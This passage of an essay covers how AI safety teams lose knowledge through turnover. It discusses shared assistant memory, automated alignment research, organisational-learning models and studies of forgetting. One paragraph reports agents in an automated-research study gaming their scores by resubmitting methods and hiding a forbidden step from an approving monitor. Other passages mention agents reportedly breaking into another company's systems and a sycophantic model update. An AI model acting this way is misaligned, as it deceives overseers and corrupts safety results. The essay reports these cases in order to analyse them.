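An agent may also never load a skill, or may load it for the wrong job, if the description is vague. A script may stop working when other software changes. Unlike a regression test, a skill leaves the agent to decide how to apply it, so two runs can produce different results. Researchers have begun to measure how much skills improve agents' work, with mixed results. Writing a skill does at least make an expert explain a procedure to a reader who knows nothing about the team, which is a good habit for any handover.

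### Shared memory between AI assistants

Someone has to write tests and skills. Hivemind, Sundaresan's proposed design, is meant to avoid this by using the memory that an AI assistant builds up while its user works. In his example, Bob solves a problem with a login system and his assistant records the reasoning. Three months later, Alice has the same problem. Her assistant sends a question to Bob's, which returns the relevant part of its record with Bob's name attached. Alice gets the answer without interrupting Bob, even if she didn't know he had worked on the problem.

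Bob's record stays on his own system. He and Alice must agree to connect, and each chooses which subjects the other's assistant may ask about. A central server passes messages between them, encrypted so that the server cannot read them. Sundaresan chose this arrangement because he suspects that employees share less when their employer can see everything they contribute. He presents this as a hypothesis, and the studies he cites on workplace monitoring include evidence for and against it.

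The assistants also exchange short descriptions of what they cover, because teams may use different words for the same thing. In one trial, they answered a question about a "compound registry" from a record filed under "drug discovery". This could be useful in AI safety. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had researchers working on "mirroring" and "emotional reliance", and a colleague searching for "sycophancy" might not have found them.

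When an employee leaves, Hivemind would turn their record into a read-only "ghost archive" that authorised colleagues could consult for a fixed period. Sundaresan suggests that future software could find knowledge held only in such an archive and prompt a successor to learn it before the period ends. None of his nine trials covered the archive. All nine succeeded, which shows that the software can pass messages as he intended, but he ran them on a single computer with three invented users and data he had written himself.

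Sundaresan acknowledges that his design, Hivemind, captures only "residues" of tacit knowledge, the traces that surface when someone works with an AI assistant. These cover part of the relational kind, one of Harry Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. Sundaresan calls the other two, bodily and collective, "inherently beyond its reach". Hivemind also misses anything a person never mentions to an assistant. It cannot help if neither assistant recognises that a piece of knowledge is relevant, which he expects to account for many failures.

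This last limit is serious for a safety team. The laser builders who copied a short electrical lead would never have told an assistant about its length, because they did not know it mattered. A record can also be wrong. Hivemind shows Alice that the answer came from Bob, but she has to check whether Bob was right and whether his answer still applies to the current model.

### AI systems that do the safety research

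In the most ambitious version of this view, AI systems do the safety research themselves, so less of the knowledge would depend on people. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tried a similar approach on ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and harmful answers to prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A revised version has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The research came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme and tested Anthropic's own models as researchers.

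For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours trying to train the failure out of a small open model. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before testing it. One monitor checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Another checked that the paper matched the code. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the model, and a separate program scored the result.

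Every round began in a fresh session, as if the whole research team had left and a new team had to work from its notes. The agent kept only a file listing what it had tried and how each attempt scored, and it could read the shared literature survey and forum. Chen and colleagues tested how much the forum and survey mattered by removing each in the sycophancy task. The agents' score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% without the forum, and from 29.4% to 20.7% without the survey. They ran each comparison only once and call the result suggestive, but it is some evidence that written records can help even when nobody remembers writing them.

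A method's score is the fraction of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that raises a model from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of three to five test scores for each failure, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on the third would score zero. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

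According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in Petri audits. But improvements from training against a single test did not carry over to other tests. A developer who trains a model to pass one regression test may therefore improve its score without changing its behaviour much.

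Chen and colleagues also gave 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years in the field, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which is partly luck because the scores are noisy. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% with 20% for the human researchers, but the 20% is an average over six proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best of those proposals.

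The agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, but this does not show that they can do without experienced colleagues. They already had experts' knowledge in written form, since all of them had read the same survey of published work, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique. Chen and colleagues say the comparison shows only whether it helps for a person to set the direction, not whether human ideas help.

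In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive, but the 65% was measured on the same Petri audit that the agent was working to improve its score on. Anthropic's full training presumably aims at many things that the audit does not measure.

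A monitor found that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), though none of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. In 26 of those cases, an agent deliberately exploited the sampling problem by resubmitting the same method in the hope that random variation would raise its score. Others imitated a test's format in the training data or hid a forbidden step from the monitor that approved methods. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that later ones might.

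They also caution that public tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that the study did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. The approved methods could have damaged abilities that nobody measured. They add that the 28 human researchers may not have represented the strongest in the field, since those at the leading companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas.

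*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a broader danger. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developer would then be wrongly confident that a model was safe. Chen and colleagues first replied that in their study an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. The revised version refers instead to benchmarks that somebody specified in advance. This is more accurate because fallible people wrote and chose the benchmarks.

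Their definition of sycophancy, for example, covers a model that gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, so it would miss some of the flattery in the GPT-4o update, such as the praise for the soggy cereal cafe. Chen and colleagues accept that their agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or too rare to have a test. They propose software to build a realistic test from a few examples of a newly discovered failure, which would automate several steps the engineer took by hand. Somebody would still have to notice those first examples and recognise them as a failure.

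## The view that memory is not the main problem

Some critics think that AI companies already know a good deal about safety and mostly lack the will to act on it, since a company can notice a failure, write a test for it, and still launch a model that does badly on the test. One could also argue that losing staff does less harm than it seems to, because newcomers notice things that experienced staff miss. Another possible argument is that lessons about old models are worth little once the models have changed. These three arguments don't depend on one another.

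### Knowing and not acting

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that "safety culture and processes" had come second to products, according to the statement Goldman and Kahn reported. He did not complain that OpenAI had forgotten anything. He had been disagreeing with the company's leaders, according to Fortune (2025), so they presumably knew what he thought. His Superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power it had been promised, and better records would not have supplied it. But his complaint was about priorities in general and didn't identify a particular warning that the leaders heard and ignored.

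David Robinson gave more detail in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment. The company releases a system, finds out what goes wrong, and strengthens the safeguards. CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează* reports his objection that this method guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the systems become more capable. One of his examples was a recent attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mint's *‘No place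 to grow artificial minds’* quotes him blaming "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

Robinson also told the journalist Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept training and deploying dangerous models while publishing reports that warned about them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). This is good evidence that memory was not the obstacle, because his own team had led the writing of those reports. However, a developer can publish a warning and deploy the model without contradicting itself if it believes its safeguards reduce the danger enough. Robinson complains that OpenAI's safeguards weren't good enough.

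OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He said it was also strengthening security in its research and testing environments, training models to carry out tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators, and improving its monitoring. Pusateri and Robinson could agree on many of the facts. If OpenAI pauses training after an incident, it has slowed down when it needed to, as Pusateri says, but it has discovered the need by trial and error, which Robinson thinks is no longer acceptable.

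Robinson's essay, though, is at least partly about a lack of knowledge rather than a failure to act on it. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, and Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as writing that they "don't know how", although other people do. He said that in his time at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. Better handovers would not solve this problem, because the company never had the knowledge in the first place. It would have to hire people from those industries and give them some influence.

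He also mentioned that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees, which supports the people who worry about losing institutional memory.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* notes that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his job was to explain the technical teams' work to outsiders. This makes him a better witness to what OpenAI knew and published than to whether a technical safeguard was strong enough. Leike had the technical background but said less about specific decisions.

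Their reasons for leaving link their cases to institutional memory. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but thought this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. If safety staff leave because nobody acts on what they know, the loss of memory is partly a result of the company's priorities. A company that offers them only more money or a longer handover will keep losing people like these.

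### March's model of organisational learning

Turnover might even be useful. The best-known argument for this is in March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). March used "exploitation" to mean refining what an organisation already does, and "exploration" to mean trying things that may not work. Exploitation usually brings results sooner and more reliably, so organisations tend to do too much of it and can get stuck with second-rate methods. March used a computer simulation to show how this might happen to an organisation's beliefs.

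In the simulation, reality is a list of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each of 50 people starts with a random belief, or no opinion, about each fact. The organisation also has a set of beliefs, which March called its code, meaning its rules, norms and received wisdom. The code starts empty. OpenAI's code would include its Model Spec, its launch checks, and whatever its staff generally believe about why past models failed.

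In each round, people learn from the code. If someone's belief about a fact differs from the one in the code, they adopt the code's version with a fixed probability, *p*₁, which measures how quickly the organisation socialises its members.

The code changes at the same time. March picks out the people who are right about more of the 30 facts than the code is, and the code may adopt their majority view. If the majority disagrees with the code about a fact, the code stays the same with probability (1 − *p*₂)^*k*. *p*₂ measures how readily the code learns, and *k* is the number of people in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who don't. If *p*₂ is 0.5 and five of these people disagree with the code while two agree, *k* is 3 and the code has a 12.5% chance of keeping its old belief.

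Nobody in the simulation checks a belief against reality. The code improves only by copying well-informed people, including their mistakes, and everyone else improves by copying the code. Eventually everyone's beliefs match the code and learning stops, even if some of those beliefs are false.

March found that organisations ended up knowing more when people conformed slowly. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (Jo, 2024) makes the reason easier to see by reducing reality to a single fact. Suppose the organisation's code is wrong about that fact and only one employee knows the truth. In each round, the code adopts her belief with probability *q*. If it doesn't, she adopts the code's belief with probability *p*, and the truth is lost for good. If neither changes, they go on to another round. The chance that the code ends up correct is *q*/(*p* + *q* −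 *pq*). With *q* at 0.5, this is 91% when *p* is 0.1 but only 53% when *p* is 0.9.

March then added turnover. In every round, each person had some chance of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, so average knowledge fell. Turnover made the code less accurate after 20 rounds when people conformed to it slowly, but a moderate amount made it more accurate when they conformed quickly, because a newcomer would occasionally be right about something that everyone else had wrong.

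Turnover mattered most when reality changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of reversing in every round, or about six reversals every ten rounds. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to the level of chance, because the code could learn nothing new from people who all agreed. When each of the 50 people had a 10% chance of being replaced in each round, or about five replacements, the code stayed moderately accurate.

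### How well the model fits AI safety

AI companies resemble March's organisation in that the models they study change often and newcomers may adopt the company's outlook quickly. Talking Points Memo suspected that even Robinson, a critic who came from outside Silicon Valley, had absorbed some of the industry's assumptions within three years.

March warned that turnover does much less good if the recruits already share the organisation's beliefs. If Robinson is right that OpenAI has hardly anyone from aviation or nuclear power, its turnover may mostly replace AI specialists with other AI specialists. One experienced reactor operator might teach the company more than several new AI specialists would.

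But in March's simulation everyone is equally likely to leave, whereas Leike and Robinson left because they disagreed with how OpenAI was run. March's code can learn only from people who disagree with it. If dissenters leave and people who agree with the company stay, turnover can reduce the variety of opinion it is supposed to increase.

March's simulated organisation also has a nearly perfect memory. People who leave take only their own beliefs with them, and the code keeps everything it has copied from them. At a real company, much of what an evaluator knows never gets into the code, and some of what does is lost when the company dissolves a team. The benefit of turnover in the simulation therefore depends on good record-keeping, which this argument was meant to show is less important.

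The simulation also conveniently assumes that the code learns only from people who know more. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, some OpenAI testers thought the model felt wrong, but the user data looked good and the company trusted the data. March's simulated organisation would have known which to believe, so his model can't show what happens when managers fail to recognise good advice or have a reason to ignore it.

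Unlike March's people, however, safety staff can test a new model and discover that an old belief about it is false. A stable team that tests often might therefore keep up with changes without needing newcomers to point them out. March also treated knowledge as a list of separate beliefs, which leaves out skills that take a long time to learn, such as reading a transcript well.

The model also can't be used to work out how much turnover is too much, because a round does not correspond to any number of months. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI lost nearly half its AGI safety staff in 2024. That sounds well beyond moderate, but to judge whether it was too much, one would need to know how fast those staff learned and how fast their subject was changing.

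Later modelling gives little support for high turnover. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* added features of real organisations to March's simulation and found that low levels of turnover were beneficial. Glance, Hogg and Huberman's *Training and Turnover in Organizations* used a different model and found that high productivity went with low turnover, and that a small increase in training could raise productivity enormously. Workers in that model improve with experience, which matters a great deal for evaluators and which March's simulation mostly leaves out. All of these results come from models, so they don't show what has happened at any AI company. But they suggest that a safety team would benefit from a few newcomers with unusual backgrounds, provided it keeps most of its experienced staff.

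### Lessons that go out of date

If AI models change every few months, a company might do better to forget some of what it has learned. A tester who remembers how the last model failed may look for the same fault and miss a new one. Managers may also keep using a method because it used to work. For example, in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that iterative deployment had worked well for chatbots, but that agents which act in the world need far more rigour and redundancy. OpenAI had learned from chatbots to rely on a method that he now considers dangerous.

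Caution can go out of date as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Sam Altman publicly opposed a full release of GPT-2 in 2019, citing its supposed dangers, but within a few years was offering the public far more capable models for free. When asked about his shifting commitments, Altman said that things in his field change "extremely quickly". Perhaps OpenAI learned that its fears about GPT-2 were exaggerated. But it also had a growing commercial reason to release models, and the change of policy alone doesn't show which mattered more.

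March's simulation can give a rough idea of how fast a lesson might lose its value. If each fact has a 2% chance of reversing per round, an initially true belief that nobody rechecks has a 72% chance of still being true after 20 rounds and a 56% chance after 50. That chance keeps falling towards 50%, the same as a coin toss, but never drops below it. So for an old lesson to be harmful as well as useless, something else has to go wrong. For instance, people might trust it too much to test it, or spend time on it that they need for newer dangers.

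The argument therefore holds only if three things are true. The new model must differ in a way that makes the lesson false, rather than just changing some of its details. The company must fail to notice this before it relies on the lesson. And following the old lesson must do more damage than starting again without it. All three are plausible for a trick that got round one model's safeguards, or for a stored test that is out of date because it is easy for a newer model.

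It is much less plausible for general lessons. Researchers were writing about sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI was still unprepared for the problem in 2025, several generations of models later. Lessons about users, such as those from Replika, should last too. Robinson himself wants AI companies to learn from aviation and nuclear power, and Tom's Hardware notes that some of the disasters those industries learned from happened more than half a century ago.

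Lessons from older models may be outdated, but companies can deal with much of that risk by recording which model a lesson came from and what evidence would show that it no longer applies. A tester could then check the lesson on the next model in an afternoon. Discarding the lesson would save that afternoon, but the company might then have to learn it again from an incident.

### Why authority also needs memory

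People who care about memory can accept most of the argument about incentives and still say that authority isn't enough. If a government gave an AI company's safety team the power to stop any launch, a team of newcomers would still have to decide which strange results were serious. They might block a harmless model or approve one with a fault their predecessors had seen. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let qualitative evidence of bad behaviour block a launch. That promise is much more useful if the people judging the evidence remember what sycophancy looked like in April 2025.

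Staff who know why a safeguard exists are also better able to defend it. A product manager might propose removing OpenAI's limits on erotic conversations because users find them annoying. A colleague who can only cite the policy will probably lose that argument. Someone who knew about Replika could say what the rule was for and whether newer protections had made it unnecessary.

But knowledge of this kind only makes a person more persuasive. Robinson had seen 12 launches and helped draft the company's safety rules, and still didn't think he could change its culture from inside. Haste and the loss of memory also make each other worse. A company in a hurry leaves its staff little time to write things down or train successors, who then have less evidence when they argue for slowing down.

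### Telling a failure of memory from a failure of will

After an incident, an investigator should first find out who knew about the danger before the company made its decision, and whether that knowledge reached the people deciding. Dated messages, test results and launch notes are better evidence than interviews, since people's memories of a warning can be self-serving. What the investigator finds points to different remedies:

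| What the investigator finds | Likely problem | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the company had ever known about the danger | Ignorance | Broader testing, and staff from other industries |
| Someone once knew, but had left, and nobody could find or understand the records | Forgetting | Longer handovers, better records, regression tests |
| Current staff knew, but the people deciding never heard | Poor communication | A launch review that asks testers for their concerns |
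| The people deciding understood the warning and went ahead | Not acting | Power for someone else to block a launch, or outside regulation |

The GPT-4o update was hardly a case of forgetting, because researchers at OpenAI were working on related problems at the time. The company admits that it relied on the numbers despite some testers' unease, which suggests that it failed to act. But it also says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and if so, poor communication was part of the explanation. The rollback is a clearer case, because OpenAI knowingly accepted some sycophancy. It restored the March version, which Altman also considered too sycophantic, and according to the Times it chose not to go back further because it would have lost other improvements.

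Going ahead despite a warning is sometimes the right decision. Testers raise many concerns, and a company that stopped for all of them would never release anything. Judging whether managers are too dismissive requires knowing how often the warnings they overruled turned out to be right. If the same failure happens again after everyone involved has read the postmortem, forgetting is a poor explanation.

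Some ignorance is also deliberate. A company that doesn't want to hear about a problem can decline to test for it, or let lawyers discourage staff from writing about it, and then truthfully say it had no record. An investigator should therefore ask how hard it would have been to find out. If one short test would have revealed the danger and managers refused a request to run it, they should not be able to blame the result on a failure of memory.

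Before each launch, a company could write a short list of the known warnings about the model, recording who accepted each risk and why. If something then went wrong, the list would show whether someone had chosen to accept that risk. A warning missing from the list would suggest that it had been forgotten or poorly communicated. Executives may dislike keeping a record of these choices, especially if a court could later order them to hand it over.

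## Whether the knowledge is lost or moves elsewhere

AI companies rarely do the same job twice, so it is hard to measure how much knowledge they lose. Factories are easier to study. If a plant needs more labour for its 181st aircraft than for its 112th, it may have lost some knowledge, and economists have used figures like these to estimate how fast plants lose it. Software researchers have counted the code that departing programmers leave behind. All these studies measure the loss to one organisation. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic keeps her knowledge, so the field may lose much less than her old employer does.

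### Aircraft, ships and ambulances

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses the company's figures for the labour that went into each one. The early aircraft followed the usual learning curve, on which labour falls by a constant percentage every time total output doubles. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose again, even though total output was still growing, and reached a second peak with the 181st aircraft in March 1980.

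Benkard could explain most of this by assuming that experience wears off. In his formula, the company's experience *E* in month *t* is

*E*ₜ = δ*E*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₁

where *q*ₜ₋₁ is the number of aircraft it finished the month before and δ is the share of old experience that survives each month. If δ is 1, the company forgets nothing. Benkard's estimate was about 0.96, which means that only 61% of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year was left at the end (0.96¹² = 0.61). Allowing for forgetting reduced the model's squared errors by more than three quarters.

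On this formula, a factory that finishes the same number of aircraft every month never accumulates more than about 25 months' worth of experience, because at that point it loses experience as fast as it gains it. If it halves its output, its experience eventually halves too. Benkard estimated that doubling experience cuts the labour per aircraft by 35% to 40%, so halving experience would raise it by roughly 54% to 67%. Lockheed's output varied far more, from four to 42 aircraft a year.

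Experience with one version of the aircraft also didn't fully carry over to another. Lockheed introduced a shorter TriStar in 1978 and built it in the same plants as the others, yet Benkard estimated that only about 70% of what workers learned on one version helped them with the other. AI developers replace their models much more often than Lockheed did, and the differences between models are probably harder to see.

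Benkard could not say how much of the forgetting was due to turnover, because his formula includes output but not employment. He had good reason to suspect turnover, since Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't get them back when orders recovered. But he also pointed to a union agreement on seniority, under which filling a single vacancy could move as many as ten people into new jobs. Those people stayed at Lockheed but still had to be retrained, which is more like OpenAI reorganising its safety teams than a wave of resignations.

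Other economists doubt that Lockheed forgot so much. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker. They argued that labour rose because parts ran short, workers went on strike, and airlines with grounded aircraft sometimes demanded spares that the factory had to take from unfinished planes. Once they allowed for such disruptions, forgetting played a much smaller role. However, they had no figures for Lockheed's parts shortages, so they used a substitute.

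Kleiner and his colleagues also found that costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. This evidence against forgetting applies less to turnover, because strikers come back, usually within months, and managers keep working in the meantime. When a safety team resigns, its manager may already have left.

The other classic case is American shipbuilding in the Second World War. *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) found that what shipyards learned through production faded quickly, but that hiring and firing had no significant effect. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used the original records in the National Archives to account for changes in the mix of ships each yard built, and estimated a far lower rate of forgetting, possibly zero.

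David and Brachet's study of ambulance companies, *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, comes closer to isolating the effect of turnover. They separated the effect of losing staff from that of remaining staff getting out of practice, and found that turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting. Ambulance crews deal with one unfamiliar case after another, so they may be a better guide to safety work than riveters are. But unlike paramedics, AI testers can usually return to last year's cases by rereading the transcripts.

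### Code whose authors have left

In software, researchers can link lost knowledge to particular people because version-control systems record who last changed each line. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Rigby, Zhou and colleagues studied Google's Chrome browser and an Avaya telecommunications system. They counted a programmer as gone after that person's final change to the code, and a file as abandoned once departed programmers accounted for at least 90% of it.

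Avaya's project lost an average of 209 files a quarter in this way. The median was 130, because a few bad quarters pulled up the average. Rigby and colleagues described those quarters using two measures that banks use to prepare for a crash. They estimated that in the worst 5% of quarters, the project would lose at least 642 files and an average of 797, nearly four times the overall average.

In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard repeated the study on eight projects, including Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. They found much the same pattern, though some extreme losses were worse than in the original study. They also found that many abandoned files stayed in the software for a long time. The exact size of the extreme losses is uncertain in all this work. Rigby and colleagues had only eight quarters of data from Avaya and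 17 from Chrome, so they estimated the worst 5% of losses by fitting a curve to very few points.

These losses are due to turnover by definition, but they are losses of authors, which may not be losses of knowledge. Both studies assume that only the last person to change a line understands it. A colleague who reviewed the change may understand it just as well, and the author may have forgotten it years before leaving. Wilson (2021), in a review also called *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, has reservations about the measure for similar reasons but says he has no better one.

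A safety team could easily adapt the method by counting the evaluations and training safeguards whose authors have all left. The count would miss everything that testers never put into code, including whatever made some of them uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But a manager could at least use it to decide where to start asking questions while the remaining experts are still there.

Rigby and colleagues also looked at who took over the abandoned files. At Avaya, 81% of these people had been on the project for at least a year, compared with 54% at Chrome. Newcomers in their first quarter adopted only 16% of files. Hiring a replacement therefore helps little at first, and the work falls to experienced colleagues, who may be scarce if several people have left together.

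A company can choose successors before people leave. Rigby and colleagues wrote software that suggested a successor for each file, based on who had worked on it or on related files. Its suggestion was the person who actually took over in 48% of cases at Avaya and 34% at Chrome. The researchers estimated that having successors could reduce the expected loss by up to 15%. That benefit is modest and depends on the company. Robillard interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies for *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice* and concluded that organisations have to adapt such remedies to their own circumstances.

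### How quickly a team loses its witnesses

A safety team's turnover rate can be used to estimate how long the team is likely to remember an event that nobody writes down. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 25% chance of leaving in any year. After three years, each person who saw the event has a 58% chance of having left (1 − 0.75³ ≈ 0.58). If *n* people know something and leave independently of one another, the chance that all of them have left after *t* years is (1 − 0.75ᵗ)ⁿ.

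| Years since the event | Witnesses still there | All gone, if one person knew | All gone, if two knew | All gone, if three knew | All gone, if five knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 6% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 42% | 58% | 33% | 19% | 6% |
| 5 | 24% | 76% | 58% | 44% | 26% |

On these figures, telling two more people cuts the chance of losing the knowledge within three years from 58% to 19%. But the calculation assumes that people leave independently of one another. Colleagues on a safety team share a manager and a budget, and they react to the same decisions. When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, it affected every member at once.

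Suppose each person still has a 58% chance of leaving within three years, but this now includes a 30% chance that the company dissolves the team and everybody leaves. If the team survives, each member has about a 40% chance of leaving for their own reasons. The chance that three people have all left is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4³, or about 34%, compared with 19% if they left independently. Telling more people hardly reduces this risk. With ten people, the chance of losing all of them is still 30%, whereas it would be below half a percent if they left independently.

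Telling someone on another team would help much more. A tester could explain a misleading result to a colleague on her own team and to someone in the group that trains the models, who would probably still be at the company if it broke up the safety team.

The example exaggerates in one respect, because members of a dissolved team sometimes stay at the company. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that slightly more than half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff stayed through the losses of 2024. Still, a team losing a steady 25% of its members a year would take more than two years to shrink that much. Kokotajlo thought people gave up one by one, but they could still have been responding to the same events at the company, which would be enough to make their departures dependent for this calculation.

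The evidence on programmers may be more reassuring. Rigby and colleagues simulated the departure of a random group of developers and found that simple estimates of this kind exaggerated the potential loss. Nassif and Robillard explain that the top contributors seem less likely to leave than others. AI safety teams can't count on their most important people staying. Superalignment lost both its leaders in the same month, and a team's head is often the person who knows why it made its decisions.

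### Moves between organisations

Some people who left took their research with them. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and joined Anthropic in the same month, saying he would continue the superalignment mission there. OpenAI had originally asked his team to build an automated alignment researcher, a system that could do much of the work of making later systems safe. The team had also studied whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who co-wrote OpenAI's paper on that question, also moved to Anthropic.

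Two years later Kirchner co-wrote Anthropic's study of AI agents that do safety research, which are very close to what OpenAI had set out to build in 2023. OpenAI lost the people, but the line of research continued at Anthropic. Because Anthropic published the results, OpenAI's remaining researchers can read them, though they can't easily ask a colleague what didn't work.

Not every such move lasts. John Schulman left Anthropic early in 2025, months after arriving from OpenAI. Each move gives new colleagues a chance to learn from the researcher, but a few months may not be long enough, as the physicists at Glasgow found.

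Other researchers have moved from developers to evaluators. Joe Benton, who co-wrote *A3*, the earlier paper on automated safety fixes, went to METR, as did Josh Engels, who had studied the inner workings of language models. METR tests models from several companies, so a person who knows how one developer's tests go wrong can look for the same mistake at others. The field may gain more from this than if the person had stayed, though the former employer has to find a replacement.

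Research on inventors supports the idea that knowledge moves with people, and that some of it flows back to the places they left. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale, 2006) used patent citations to follow inventors who had moved. Their knowledge flowed back to their former locations about 50% more than it would have if they had never lived there, which suggests that they kept in touch with people they knew there. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who changed companies and found that a new employer was more likely to build on an engineer's earlier work when it lay outside the company's usual expertise.

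Patent data overstate how much knowledge survives a researcher's departure, because a patented idea has already been written down and published. Much of what a safety researcher knows is confidential or concerns failed attempts, and nobody patents those. An old friend at another AI company may also be afraid to talk.

Some of what researchers know may be less useful when they move to another company. Knowing how users become attached to a chatbot is useful at any company that has one, but knowing why OpenAI's launch software ignores a certain warning is nearly useless outside OpenAI. When the person who knows this leaves, the knowledge is lost in practice, even though she still remembers it. Keeping an existing safeguard working depends heavily on this second kind of knowledge, so the career paths of well-known researchers probably make the field seem to retain more knowledge than it does.

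### Exit agreements, trade secrets and unpublished failures

OpenAI's old exit agreements discouraged public criticism, but they did not stop people such as Leike from working for a rival. After reporters published the details, the company dropped the non-disparagement terms in May 2024 and released most former employees from them.

California, where most of the large American developers are based, refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that ban someone from joining a competitor, so researchers there can change employers unusually easily. They still have ordinary confidentiality duties and may not take files or reveal trade secrets. A researcher can bring a general understanding that users reward flattery to her new job, but she can't reveal the exact mix of reward signals that her old employer used.

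Knowledge of what failed counts as a trade secret more often than one might expect. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most American states have adopted, says that a secret can consist of expensive research proving that a process will not work, since a competitor would save money by knowing it. Such knowledge is often the most valuable thing a new colleague could share with a safety team, but a cautious researcher may keep quiet while her new team spends three months on a method she knows is hopeless.

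Companies also hold back safety research that would reveal too much about how they build their models. Tan (2026), in *Notes*, suspects that AI companies have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish because it is so close to their secrets about the later stages of training. He suggests this might be why an Anthropic post on how the company shapes Claude's motivations gave so little detail. Tan makes clear that he is guessing, and an outsider can't tell whether a post with little detail leaves research out or reports all there was. But the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows why he may be right. OpenAI could not have explained the cause of the sycophancy without discussing its reward signals, which it described only in general terms.

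Some non-profits also keep research secret. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, decided to keep most of its new research private by default because it worried that some results might speed up the development of dangerous AI. In 2020 it said that the research had largely failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, has pointed to some published papers that he considers failures. But one critic complained that, for some subjects, nobody outside the institute really knew what it had tried or how it had gone wrong.

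MIRI's original worry was that a promising idea might help someone build a dangerous system. A detailed account of a dead end usually carries less risk, so the worry does not justify withholding everything. Without such an account, newcomers may repeat the work or avoid a good approach because they have heard vaguely that MIRI tried it. The only complete record of the work is still in the memories of the people who did it, and several of them have since moved on to other things.

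### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

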